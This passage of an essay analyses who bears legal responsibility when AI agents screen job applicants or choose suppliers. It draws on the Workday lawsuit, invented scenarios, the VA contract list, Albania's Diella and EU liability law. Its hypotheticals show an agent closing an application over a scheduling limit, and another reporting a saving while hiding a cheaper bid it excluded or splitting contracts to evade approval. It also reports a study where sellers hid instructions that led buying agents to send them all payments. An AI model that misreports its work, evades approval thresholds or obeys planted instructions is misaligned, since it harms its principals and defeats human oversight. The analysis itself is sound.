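Lin's ruling leaves unclear what counts as an agent. American courts often turn to the *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law. Under it, the principal, here the employer, must agree that the agent will act for it, and the agent must accept the role, act on the principal's behalf and be subject to its control. Three of these requirements are easy to establish when an employer buys screening software. Control is harder to establish because the employer cannot see how the product calculates a score or supervise it while it works. A vendor that the employer cannot direct looks more like an independent contractor, and it could argue that this puts it outside the statute.

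Chang replies that the law requires a right to control, which an employer keeps even if it seldom uses it. The employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, change their settings, audit the results and override individual outcomes. It has handed over the moment-to-moment work of screening. Under the *Restatement*, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement. A client, for example, can dismiss a lawyer but can't dictate the lawyer's opinion. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion", in which the principal has given up the substance of the decision and the agent's output largely determines it.

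How much weight the software's output carries then determines whether the vendor is an agent. A vendor that supplies a searchable database with no scores is only providing a tool, while one whose software rejects people before any human sees them is an agent. Some products make recommendations but leave the rejecting to a recruiter. Chang would treat their vendors as agents if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations. As evidence, plaintiffs could cite advertising that promises a large cut in the time recruiters spend on screening. By that reasoning, they could also cite LinkedIn's figure for how many fewer profiles its Hiring Assistant customers review.

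This is a plausible reading of the law, but Chang is less careful about the facts. Chang states that Workday's software rejects applicants autonomously and treats fast rejection emails as confirmation. Workday says customers can set their own rules, such as rejecting anyone unwilling to relocate, and that these rules trigger an immediate email without any AI. An email at one in the morning is good evidence that a computer sent the rejection, but it doesn't show whether the employer or Workday set the rule the computer applied.

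A Californian regulation of October 2025 and the plaintiffs' latest complaint use much the same idea as Lin. Chang also finds this significant, and counts the three as independent. But the regulation and the complaint both came after Lin's ruling, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to adopt its language.

The kind of control that makes somebody an agent may also be too limited to make it fair to blame the employer. An employer that does not know a product marks down applicants for career breaks has no reason to exercise its right to cancel. The right to audit is more useful, because an employer can compare the results for older and younger applicants, or for people with and without a career break, even if it does not know how the model works. If it could have run that comparison and did not, it had a fair chance to prevent the outcome.

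Workday responded in November 2026 that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. Chang's own test gives this some support. If agency depends on how closely recruiters follow a score, the answer may differ between employers, or between vacancies at the same employer. Lin's provisional view in 2025 was that the main question is the same for everybody, namely whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, however much attention a particular employer pays to it.

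These are separate questions, and a court may need to answer both. The Washington hiring experiment gives some reason to expect less variation between recruiters than Workday suggests, because participants closely followed biased recommendations. Treating each job separately would also hide the harm at issue, which shows up only across many decisions.

### A dispute that predates agents

The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. These features score, rank and retrieve, but nothing in either side's description suggests that they plan or choose their own steps, so they are not AI agents.

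Yet the usual difficulties are all present. The vendor says the employers decide, but the employers cannot see how its software scores applicants. Applicants do not know whether the software scored them, and the records available to the court lack the information needed to tell whether it treated older people worse. The likely causes are the division of labour between two companies and decisions about what to record, since planning by software cannot have caused any of this.

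### One rejection by a recruiting agent

A recruiting agent could still make matters worse. Suppose the manufacturing company has one agent handle all the hiring for the maintenance job, up to the final interview. The example is invented, but LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant already handles searching, messaging and scheduling, and Fetch and Spotlight cover parts of searching and scoring. The automated interview is the most speculative part.

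The agent first searches for candidates and adds the twelve-month filter, which excludes the engineer. Nobody has rejected the engineer at this point, because there is no application. The agent stores "recently employed" as a criterion for the vacancy.

A week later the engineer sees the advertisement and applies. The agent screens the application against its stored criteria. The technical skills match well but the recent work history does not, so the agent rates the application "fair", which is enough for a short automated interview.

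The agent bases its interview questions on the weak points in the screening result, so it spends most of the conversation on the career break and little on machinery. Its summary accurately reports "limited evidence of current technical skills", but the evidence is limited because the agent asked very few questions about those skills.

The engineer still qualifies for a call with the recruiter, but asks for a time after six because of a sick parent. The agent has access to the recruiter's calendar during office hours and an instruction to fill five slots by Friday. It offers three afternoon times. When the engineer accepts none of them within two days, the agent gives the slot to the next candidate and sends a polite message closing the application. The recruiter sees five booked calls and approves the schedule.

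It is hard to say which step in this sequence rejected the engineer. The filter did not stop the engineer from applying, and the score and interview were good enough to continue. The scheduling step ended the application for a reason unrelated to merit. But the earlier steps mattered too, because the agent might have tried harder to find a time for a candidate it had rated "strong". The interview summary is a product of the low score, though it looks like independent support for it. Someone who read the four records separately could find each one reasonable.

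Greater autonomy could strengthen a rejected applicant's position on who can be held liable. An agent that invents its own criteria does more than apply the employer's "in a rote way", so its vendor would find it harder to compare the product to a spreadsheet. A sourcing agent might also revive the theory, which failed in *Mobley*, that the vendor is an employment agency. The law separately covers these agencies, which find candidates for employers and may not refuse to refer people on prohibited grounds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the theory because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers, which is what a sourcing agent does.

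However, disparate impact would become harder to prove, because a claim has to identify a specific practice. The first complaint against Workday failed partly because it was unclear which use of which tool was at fault. With the recruiting agent, the practice could be the filter, the stored criterion, the choice of interview questions or the two-day limit, and the agent might use different criteria for the next vacancy. Workday already argues that three fairly stable features, configured by different customers, are too varied for a single case. A vendor whose agent improvises for every vacancy could argue this more strongly.

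The plaintiffs' best reply would be to treat the use of the agent as the practice and compare outcomes over thousands of runs. In 2025 Lin accepted a similarly broad description for the purpose of sending notices, but the March hearing is about whether it will survive the next stage. The comparison would also miss people whom a search filter removes before they hear of a vacancy. They never apply, so they fall outside the *Mobley* collective, which consists of people who did. Unlike Mobley, they don't receive an email that might make them suspicious.

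The employer could prevent most of this without changing the model. It could settle the criteria in advance, ask every applicant the same technical questions, and bar the agent from closing an application over a scheduling problem. It could also show the recruiter a list of people whose applications ended without anyone rejecting them. These measures would somewhat limit how much the agent can adapt, but it would still do nearly all the work.

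### Finding out what happened

Applicants can make these arguments only if they learn that software was involved. Unlike Mobley, the applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute, which regulate companies that compile reports about people for others to use. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

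Chang attributes this choice to Eightfold's product, which recommends candidates to a recruiter and does not reject anyone by itself, so it would be harder to argue that Eightfold is the employer's agent. That may be part of the reason, although HiredScore also makes recommendations and is part of the *Mobley* collective. Another advantage for applicants is that a claim under the reporting laws does not require proof that a score was biased, because these laws govern what a company compiles about a person and how it must treat that person. If the applicants succeed, others might gain the right to see evidence they would need for a discrimination claim. The court would first have to accept that an AI assessment of a candidate is the kind of report these laws cover.

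New York City's Local Law 144 is intended to make employers produce evidence before anyone complains. It requires those that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement of the law. Mills also reports that Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

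Weak enforcement is a particular problem for this type of law. An employer that ignores it publishes no audit and sends no notice, so candidates have little way of knowing that a tool was used, and the city cannot rely on their complaints to find violations. Inspectors would have to ask employers what software they run. If an employer uses a recruiting agent, they would also have to ask what the agent is allowed to do, since an audit of the scores would not show that an application had ended because of a phone call at six o'clock.

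## Procurement: agents that choose suppliers and commit money

An agent that places an order commits its company to pay, whereas one that sends an interview invitation commits an employer to very little. Purchasing mistakes can therefore be expensive, but some are easier to deal with than hiring mistakes, because the buyer and the supplier have a contract and lawyers have decades of experience with contracts made by computers.

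A buyer usually specifies what it needs, finds suppliers, compares their bids, negotiates, places an order and pays. Software has long handled routine orders, such as restocking when supplies run low. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, noted in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) that businesses mainly used automated contracting for low-risk transactions or on platforms with agreed rules. It expected AI to extend the practice to negotiating strategy and more complicated terms.

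In 2021 Walmart began using a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate discounts and payment terms with smaller suppliers. A 2022 article in Harvard Business Review, co-written by a Walmart executive, reported that the first trial reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%.

Payment systems for agents followed in 2025. *Nobody to Blame* (rawveg) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets verified agents pay on a consumer's behalf. Google's payment protocol for agents relies on digitally signed "mandates", according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Each of these systems covers part of a purchase, and combined they would let one agent go from a savings target to a signed contract.

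### A purchase that met its target

The figures in this example are invented. The manufacturing company spends $500,000 a year on hydraulic seals, and its purchasing director tells an agent to cut that by 10%. The agent writes a specification, asks for bids and receives three: $490,000 from the current supplier, $448,000 from Cedar, and $430,000 from Birch.

The agent then looks up the bidders in a database of quality certificates. Birch's certificate expired in March. Birch renewed it at the end of April, but the database copies the official register only at the start of April and October, so in September it still shows the March expiry date. The agent drops Birch and signs a one-year contract with Cedar.

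The agent reports a saving of $52,000, or 10.4%, so the run looks like a success. But choosing Birch would have saved the company $70,000. The mistake costs the company $18,000 and Birch loses a $430,000 contract, yet neither has an obvious reason to investigate.

| Setting | Who chose it | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: cut the cost by 10% | Purchasing director | Any bid up to $450,000 counted as a success, so nothing prompted a second look |
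| Spending limit: $2 million a year across all contracts | Finance director | It left room for the contract with Cedar |
| Approval threshold: a person approves contracts above $500,000 | Finance director | Nobody saw the contract before the agent signed it |
| Data source: a certificate database with two updates a year | Vendor, as the default setting; the company's IT department accepted it | It supplied the wrong expiry date |

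The vendor and the IT department are most closely linked to the error. Anyone who knew the update schedule could have predicted that some entries would be wrong. The two directors could not have known about Birch's certificate, but they let an agent exclude bidders without telling anyone. The company as a whole can fairly be held accountable for the result, even if no single employee deserves much blame.

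Suppose the finance director lowers the approval threshold to $250,000, so that a purchasing manager must approve the contract. If the screen shows only Cedar's price and the 10.4% saving, the manager will probably approve it and become a moral crumple zone, held responsible for an exclusion the screen did not show.

The agent might also bypass the manager by signing two half-year contracts of $224,000 each. Employees sometimes split orders like this to escape scrutiny, but an agent could do it without that intent, because the smaller contracts go through. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the threshold to the total it commits to each supplier in a year.

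Now suppose the agent must record why it drops a bidder, with the source and date of its information, and a person must accept the exclusion before the agent can sign. The manager reads that the agent dropped the cheapest bidder because of a five-month-old database entry. One email to Birch would settle the matter, and a manager who had time to send it but didn't would deserve blame for the result.

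Checking every exclusion could take a lot of time, so the company might require a check only when the excluded bid is cheaper than the winning one. It could also have the agent tell Birch why its bid was excluded, since Birch has the new certificate and a strong motive to produce it.

### When a contract made by software binds the buyer

Under the Model Law, which has legal force only in countries that enact it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, so the company cannot get out of its contract with Cedar by showing that no person approved it. If the buyer and the supplier have agreed on a procedure for attributing the software's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, UNCITRAL's text attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled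 its settings and who benefited from the action. In this example, they point mainly to the manufacturing company.

An unexpected outcome does not change the attribution, because a business normally bears the risk of what its own systems produce. Article 8 of the Model Law offers countries an optional exception. Under it, Cedar could not rely on the agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and Cedar knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

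If the agent mistakenly ordered a hundred years' supply of seals, Cedar ought to suspect an error, and the company could probably refuse the order. The exception would not help with the mistake about Birch, because Cedar had no way of knowing why a competitor had dropped out. It also covers only the output the other side might rely on, not the internal operations that led to it.

American law leads to a similar result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The term covers any program that acts without human review, so it includes much simpler software than AI agents. The official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts if the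 program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Rules that depend on what a party knew are harder to apply. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to swap ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program, since the program could only follow the programmer's instructions.

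Nobody writes an AI agent's offers in advance, so a court would need other evidence of what a party knew or intended. One suggestion during the drafting of the Model Law was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. UNCITRAL decided to leave the question to judges.

An internal spending limit may not protect the company against a supplier such as Cedar. If the agent exceeds a limit that Cedar cannot see, Cedar has no reason to doubt the order. If the order came with a signed mandate stating the limit, Cedar would know that the company had not authorised the excess.

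### Who bears the loss

These rules establish that the company owes Cedar $448,000. They do not decide whether the vendor, the database or anyone else must reimburse the $18,000 that the company overpaid. The Model Law leaves a buyer's claims against its software provider to other law, so the company's chance of recovering the money depends largely on its contract with the vendor, which may disclaim liability for such losses. Birch has no contract with the vendor or the database, and may never learn that the entry was out of date.

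In a 2026 survey of American and British consumers by Riskified, a fraud-prevention firm, 50.8% thought the AI platform should be responsible for unauthorised purchases, rawveg reports. Consumers often have separate legal protection against unauthorised card payments, but businesses that buy from each other usually have to arrange protection by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

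### How agents behave as buyers

Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market to find out how well agents buy things. In its larger version, 100 agents bought on behalf of customers from 300 agents that represented businesses. In the restaurant market, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The buying agents searched a directory, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with a simple formula:

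utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value of a purchase that fits is set at twice the average price of the items. A meal that costs $10 on average is therefore worth $20, so a customer who pays $9 gains $11 if everything fits, but loses $9 if the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none. Whether the agent is buying a meal or hydraulic seals, a low price doesn't help if it has overlooked a requirement.

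When the search supplied the three best matches, the customers' total benefit came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But with 100 search results instead of three, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they could see.

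Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and usually ignoring the third almost completely. The customer loses out when a better offer arrives later. This bias also gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, or hiding instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

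Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a company would get today. The market was also artificial, and its agents did not learn from earlier purchases. The results still help show which faults a buyer could avoid with the same model. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the preference for early offers reflects a deeper limitation of current language models. In a sealed-bid tender, though, the buyer opens all the bids together after a deadline, so none of them comes first. The software around an agent could enforce the same procedure and shuffle the bids before the model reads them.

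Hidden instructions are different because the weakness lies partly in the model. But a supplier that plants a false instruction is an obvious party to blame, because it controls the wording and knows the likely effect. Under Article 8, the supplier would also know that the buyer did not expect the resulting order. It might argue that the buyer should have expected such tricks by now, but it would still be subject to the ordinary law of fraud.

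In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, chose stock and set prices, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of what it had paid, and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then did much better. Anthropic changed the models and procedures together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

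### Cancelling contracts at Veterans Affairs

Buyers also decide which contracts to end. In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave part of this work to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged, and found that he had a working version on his second day in the job.

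The code sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model, with a prompt asking whether the service was essential. Lavingia labelled those classed as non-essential "MUNCHABLE", and the code flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It was not an AI agent, because it did not plan or take any action on the contracts.

Many of the errors had simple causes. The opening pages of a contract contain little detail, and when they included several dollar amounts, the model sometimes picked the wrong one. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases. ProPublica's closer analysis of the instructions found that Lavingia told the model to spare work that directly supported patient care but did not explain how a hospital system operates, and the model marked a contract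 for internet service for cancellation.

Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica does not establish whether reviewers of Lavingia's list worked under the same limits.

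It is also unclear how much the list influenced the cancellations. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had ended, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts. If it had picked those 600 at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000. The overlap by itself is therefore weak evidence that the list influenced the VA's decisions. The true overlap may be larger than two dozen, because the VA did not publish a reliable list of its cancellations. Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655, dozens more than appeared on the VA's own lists, according to ProPublica.

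With the recruiting agent, the employer knew who approved the invitations but not how the software had narrowed the field. The VA's software can be inspected because Lavingia published a version of the code, but the record of human decisions is missing. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. An investigator could explain most of the tool's mistakes from the code. Holding anyone accountable for a cancellation would also require knowing who signed it, what that person had read, and how long the review took. The VA could have recorded all of this whatever model it used.

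### What Albania's AI minister has decided

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. Until then, Diella had been a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services.

There is still no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract or rejected a bid. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that it remained a chatbot. In November Rama said work on the new electronic procurement system was about to begin and Diella was being prepared to help with every stage, from technical specifications to bid evaluation. The government's account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), adds that people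 will still make the decisions. The economy minister had set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

According to the news site Charter 97, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded in a December 2025 analysis that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the government's later description of a system it had yet to build, unless the experts meant that Diella had helped with information or paperwork.

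Diella's title of minister doesn't make it accountable. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Parliament can therefore question Rama, who has the power to change or stop the project. It is less clear who would answer to a company that lost a tender because of Diella's advice.

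Rama promised that Diella would make tenders "100% incorruptible". A program cannot take a bribe, but the people who choose its data, write its instructions and control access to it can. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Those tenders did not include Diella's development, and the investigation continues.

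Rama also wants Diella to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect documents themselves. But an outdated entry in one register could harm an Albanian bidder just as the certificate database harmed Birch, unless bidders can see and correct their files before anyone uses them.

### What a losing bidder can demand

A company that spends its own money generally owes losing bidders no explanation, so if Birch asked why it lost, the manufacturing company could ignore the question. But American law forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, and courts in England and Canada have sometimes held that a buyer who invites formal bids must consider them properly.

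Public buyers have stricter duties. For larger contracts, EU law requires them to publish their selection criteria in advance. A losing bidder can ask why it was unsuccessful, who won and what advantages the winning bid had, and the buyer must answer within 15 days. The buyer must also normally wait at least ten days between announcing its decision and signing the contract, so that bidders can challenge the decision.

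In the United States, a losing bidder for a negotiated federal contract can request a debriefing within three days of hearing about the award. It can also protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest usually suspends work on the contract until the office decides.

If Birch had bid for an EU public contract, the authority's reasons should have revealed the wrong expiry date, and the waiting period would have given Birch time to produce its new certificate. The same rules restrict an agent that invents criteria. If an authority's agent preferred bidders with recent press coverage, a losing bidder could challenge the award because the authority had never announced that criterion. The maintenance engineer could not make that argument against the twelve-month filter.

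To use these rights, a bidder needs to know the real reason the authority rejected its bid. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of that reason. It would be safer to have the agent score every bid against the published criteria, and store the scores and the data they were based on, before the authority announces a winner.

Companies whose contracts the VA ended have different rights, because they had already won the work. Federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience. The contractor can then claim payment for completed work and for the cost of winding down, but usually not for the profit it expected. Proof that a tool misread the contract would seldom be enough to get the contract back.

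Job applicants have no contract with the vendor whose software assesses them, and usually none with the employer. A winning supplier has a contract with the buyer, and the two can agree in advance which of them will pay for an agent's errors. A losing bidder is in much the same position as a job applicant, but it knows that it made a bid, keeps records of it, and may have enough money at stake to justify hiring a lawyer.

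A supplier that the agent never invites to bid has none of these advantages. Public authorities normally have to advertise large contracts, so the supplier can still come forward. But a private company's agent can leave the supplier off the list without the supplier ever finding out, as the recruiting agent did with the engineer.

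## How law and contracts assign responsibility

An applicant or supplier who discovers that an agent caused a loss still needs a legal ground for making someone pay. General law offers several, all much older than AI agents, and they differ mainly in what the claimant must prove. Legislators have recently added rules, while developers and vendors have written contracts that shift much of the risk to their customers.

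### One burst seal under four doctrines

Courts often refuse compensation when carelessness has made somebody lose only money or an opportunity, so the engineer and Birch are poor cases for comparing the doctrines. Suppose instead that the manufacturing company's purchasing agent misreads a unit of pressure and orders a hydraulic seal too weak for its machine. The seal bursts, and oil runs into the house next door, causing $100,000 of damage. The agent's vendor never tested how the agent handled units, and the company let it choose safety-critical parts without an engineer's check. Assume that a court with all the facts would put 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the company.

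Negligence is liability for carelessness. The neighbour must show that the vendor or the company owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that this failure caused the damage, and that damage of this kind was foreseeable. Under strict product liability, the neighbour must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

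When two parties are jointly and severally liable for the same harm, the claimant may demand the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can then seek the other's share. This is a rule for collecting money, and it applies only when somebody is already liable.

| Rule | What the neighbour must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each party paying its own share | Carelessness by each, causation, foreseeable damage | Vendor $60,000, company $40,000 |
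| The same, with the vendor bankrupt | The same | Company $40,000; the neighbour loses $60,000 |
| Negligence with joint and several liability, vendor bankrupt | The same | Company $100,000 |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the agent product, damage, causation | Vendor $100,000 |
| Vicarious liability | A wrongful act by a worker in the course of the job | Company $100,000 if a human buyer had carelessly made the mistake; unsettled for an agent |

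Negligence is the hardest claim for the neighbour to prove, because they would need the agent's trace, the vendor's test records and the company's settings. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that the vendor was careless, but someone would still have to show that the misread unit caused the harm from the oil. American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product.

The last row is uncertain because vicarious liability holds one party liable for a wrong that another committed, and software cannot legally commit a wrong. A court could treat the agent as a tool and ask only whether the company used it carelessly. Or it could ask whether the purchase would have been careless if a person had made it, and hold the company liable if so. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 for something like the second approach, which judges AI by objective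 standards of conduct rather than intentions.

In an early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that travellers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, though a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and, by the tribunal's account, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

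The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The chatbot gave a wrong answer but took no actions, so the case did not settle the harder questions about agents. The case was also unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, while the engineer has no comparable record.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it gives the person harmed |
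|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December; several countries are late | Compensation without proof of carelessness, for a short list of harms |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly information |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Nothing |
| California AB 316 | In force | A defendant cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
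| Connecticut SB 5 | Partly in force | An employer cannot use its software as a defence against discrimination claims; notices come later |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed in May, replacing a 2024 act | Duties on companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Official guidance, updated in May | No right to compensation |

### Product liability reaches software

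The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under its own name. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that puts its brand on another company's agent is therefore liable for the agent's defects even if the firm was not at fault. The definition also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, so the manufacturing company could be liable as a manufacturer if it had built the purchasing agent itself.

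If the vendor built it, the vendor would owe the neighbour the full $100,000. The company's carelessness would not reduce that sum, because a third party's contribution does not count against the injured person. If the error came from a defective model, the developer would be jointly and severally liable as the maker of a component. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's product design or from the instructions the vendor gave the developer. With an agent, they would have to argue over whether the model or the scaffold misread the unit.

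The directive's rules on evidence matter most for agents. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that claimants have long struggled because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people those products injure. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the vendor then withholds the relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor that refuses to hand over or explain a trace therefore takes a legal risk. The court can also keep trade secrets confidential, which answers part of the vendor's usual objection to disclosure.

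A second presumption covers technical complexity. If the neighbour faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, and the vendor may try to rebut this. This lowers the standard of proof when nobody can establish why a model acted as it did. It would help the neighbour much less if the trace were missing altogether, because the neighbour also needs evidence to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

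A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Vendors may well use this defence for odd behaviour that appears only in long runs. But under the directive, this must hold for the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A vendor that hosts its agent and updates it every week would have to show that nobody could have discovered the problem at any point in that time. Countries may drop this defence, and Finland intends to.

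These rules do not help the maintenance engineer or Birch. The directive compensates death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Its recitals state that discrimination and pure economic loss do not create liability by themselves. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Birch. The engineer would need a harm such as a medically recognised psychological injury, and proof that a defect caused it.

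A claimant's rights also depend on their country. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (June 2026) found that only Hungary had finished writing the directive into national law, while 13 of the 27 member states, including France and Spain, had taken no meaningful public steps. Sweden and Finland had dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical complexity, which would make the presumption easier to use there. Five days before the deadline, Austria still had no government bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline will have to rely on older national law for now. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

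### The AI Act and the directive that failed

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct and leaves compensation almost entirely to other law. It lists employment among its high-risk uses but not ordinary purchasing, so much of it applies to the engineer's case and very little to Birch's. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, usually the vendor. Providers must manage risks, document the system, design it for logging and human oversight, and have it assessed before sale.

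Deployers have lighter duties. Under *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of what an approver needs, but they don't limit how many cases one person may handle. An employer could therefore try to argue that the reviewer with 54 seconds per application was properly trained and authorised.

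Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. It is unclear whether this duty covers people whom a search filter removed before anyone considered them. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. An engineer who complains after that could find that the employer has already lawfully deleted the logs. By contrast, a claimant under the Product Liability Directive has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the party liable.

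Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. The third is the easiest to do by accident. For example, a manufacturing company that sets up a general-purpose assistant to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a recruiting system and takes on the provider's duties.

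The original provider then loses that role but must still cooperate. Under amendments from July 2026, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. Because of one sentence in a vendor's documentation, the company could therefore have to document a model it cannot inspect, with no right to the vendor's help. The act separately requires a high-risk provider and the suppliers of its models and tools to have a written agreement on information. A supplier that prohibited the use would probably argue that it never agreed to supply a high-risk provider.

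That would create considerable legal pressure, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, days before they were due to start. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

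In the meantime, the engineer's best argument in Europe rests on the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. An employer would answer that its recruiter approved the shortlist. The engineer could reply that no one saw the exclusion, so no one approved it.

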